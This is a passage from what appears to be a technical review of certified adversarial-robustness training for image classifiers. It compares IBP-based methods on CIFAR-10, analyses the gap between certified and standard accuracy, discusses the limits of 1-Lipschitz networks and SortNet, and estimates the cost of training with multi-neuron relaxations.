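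Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the student to bring its activations before the last layer closer to the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals.

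### Current accuracies on CIFAR-10

Comparisons between these methods have been unreliable because researchers tuned some of them much more than others. When *CTBENCH* (2024) evaluated them with a common training schedule and systematic tuning, the advantage claimed for recent methods shrank considerably but did not disappear.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. They gave each method 300 trials per benchmark and verified the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

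The first four rows below show one trade-off per method and radius from this search. The other rows come from separate studies without equal tuning. All the networks are CNN7 except SortNet, which is discussed below.

| Training method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
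| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Adversarial training | 88.23% | 1.2% | 78.16% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the teachers of CC-Dist. For these teachers, De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds per image. Although their certified accuracy is low, AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, failed on 73.26% of the test images at 2/255 and on 41.62% at 8/255.

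Differences of less than half a point in the table mean little, because repeated training runs of the same method can vary by that much. At 8/255, plain IBP from 2018 therefore matches SABR and MTL-IBP in certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

The figures are probably also too high, because most researchers in this area tune their settings on the test images, as Kaulen and colleagues did in their main experiments. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method gave worse trade-offs at 2/255.

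### Why certified networks are less accurate

At 8/255, the certified networks' standard accuracy is about 23 points lower than that of the adversarially trained ones. Loose bounds at verification time account for almost none of this difference. On average, AutoAttack fails on 36.40% of test images for CC-Dist, and the verifier proves 35.05% robust, so at most 1.4% of images are robust but unproved. At 2/255, the gap between these two percentages is larger, about six points.

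Mirman and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't fit these experiments well, though they present it as an explanation for the accuracy gap. Corollary 5.12 concerns radii all the way up to the midpoint between differently labelled points. At ε = 8/255, the boxes around two images touch only if the images differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel, which must be rare for photographs of different things. At any fixed radius below that midpoint, the approximation theorems guarantee that there is a network IBP can certify, even one that matches an adversarially trained teacher wherever the teacher is robust.

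That network may be far too large to train, so network size is a more plausible cause. CNN7 is clearly large enough to be accurate and hard to attack, since the teachers have the same architecture, but it may still be too small to be both in a form that is easy to bound. For 1 − |x|, two ReLUs are enough for a network, but one construction used 1,000 to get a network that IBP can certify at almost every radius. Larger networks help in practice. With MTL-IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 53.81% to 56.36% when Balauca and colleagues used a CNN5 with about four times as many parameters.

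Other experiments change only the training, which shows how much better networks of the same size can be. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues used better tuning alone to raise CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy by almost nine points and its certified accuracy by almost four over its results in *CTBENCH*. De Palma's teachers added 1.8 points of standard accuracy and 0.9 points of certified accuracy to CC-IBP. Part of the gap at this radius therefore existed because training had failed to find good weights.

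IBP also restricts the network more than robustness requires, because the loss penalises wide bounds even where the true outputs vary little. One test of this explanation is to replace IBP with MTL-IBP, with both methods tuned equally. At 2/255, the change adds 10.7 points of standard accuracy and 8.6 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, it adds only 3.2 points of standard accuracy and leaves certified accuracy unchanged.

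Accuracy and robustness may also conflict even without a certifier. Adversarial training uses no relaxation, yet its standard accuracy falls from 88.23% at 2/255 to 78.16% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues used only unattacked images to train a student to imitate a teacher that was robust at 8/255. The student was 2.4 points more accurate than the teacher, but it withstood AutoAttack on only 0.52% of images, compared with 42.48% for the teacher. These results suggest a conflict under current training methods but don't prove that one is unavoidable. They also don't explain why certified networks lose a further 23 points.

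The data do not impose a limit of 35% on certified accuracy at 8/255, so they do not explain the plateau there either. SortNet reaches 40.39% with about the same standard accuracy as the best ReLU networks. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. By the approximation theorems, a large enough ReLU network could match SortNet's certified accuracy, so any such limitation must come from size or training.

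At a radius of 2/255, experiments have traced a good part of the gap to poor tuning and to IBP restricting the network too much. At 8/255, addressing these problems closes little of the gap. Training networks of increasing size at this radius, with equally careful tuning at each size, would help distinguish a lack of capacity from a failure of training.

### Networks that can only change slowly

SortNet belongs to a family of networks that need no relaxation because their architecture makes them 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no score changes by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. Within a box of radius ε around an image, a margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε, so a margin above 2ε at the image proves robustness. At ε = 8/255, a margin of 0.063 is enough.

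A simple way to build such a network is to require that the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1 and to use activations that never increase the distance between two values. This rules out the usual network for the maximum, y + ReLU(x − y), because the weights of x − y already add up to 2. No other network of this type can compute max(x, y) either. For any neuron h in it,

|h(1, 0) − h(0, 0)| + |h(0, 1) − h(0, 0)| ≤ 1.

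The inputs x and y satisfy this inequality. If a layer's neurons satisfy it, so does any weighted sum of them, because the absolute weights add up to at most 1. The activation can only make the differences smaller, so the inequality also holds for the output. For the maximum, however, the left side is 1 + 1 = 2.

The restriction becomes severe with more inputs. In an example with d inputs, the origin has the label − and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 have the label +. The function "largest coordinate minus 1/2" classifies all these points robustly at every radius below 1/2. In a network of the simple type, the d changes in output from the origin to the other points add up to at most 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/d. The network's Lipschitz bound can therefore certify all the points only up to a radius of 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels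 of an MNIST image.

This labelling is the logical function OR, a Boolean function, meaning one that assigns one of two labels to each string of zeros and ones. The 2022 paper that introduced SortNet used such functions to study the limits of Lipschitz networks. SortNet avoids the problem by sorting a neuron's inputs by size before weighting them. A neuron that puts all its weight on the largest input returns the maximum and is still 1-Lipschitz.

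The design has not replaced ReLU networks. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is about eight points lower than that of the best ReLU networks, and its standard accuracy is 12 to 14 points lower. Jovanović and colleagues mention that a related design, the ℓ∞-distance network, is also difficult to optimise.

### Training with joint relaxations

Mao and colleagues propose training with multi-neuron relaxations because they give exact bounds on more networks. No published study appears to have done this yet. Balauca and colleagues point out that PGPE would make this possible, since it needs only the loss's value, not its gradient, but they did not try it.

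The closest experiment used α-CROWN, which is still a single-neuron relaxation. On a very small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, PGPE training with α-CROWN gave 85.15% certified accuracy, compared with 85.00% for PGPE with DeepPoly and 82.46% for ordinary IBP training. Balauca and colleagues ran only one step of α-CROWN's slope optimisation to keep the computation manageable.

Joint relaxations would take far longer. On the MNIST network trained with DiffAI, PRIMA needed an average of 11 seconds per image. At that speed, bounding the 60,000 training images once would take about a week. PGPE would require doing this for 256 noisy networks, so a single pass through the data would take more than five years. So far, this research has used joint relaxations only after training, in verifiers such as MN-BaB, to prove robustness.
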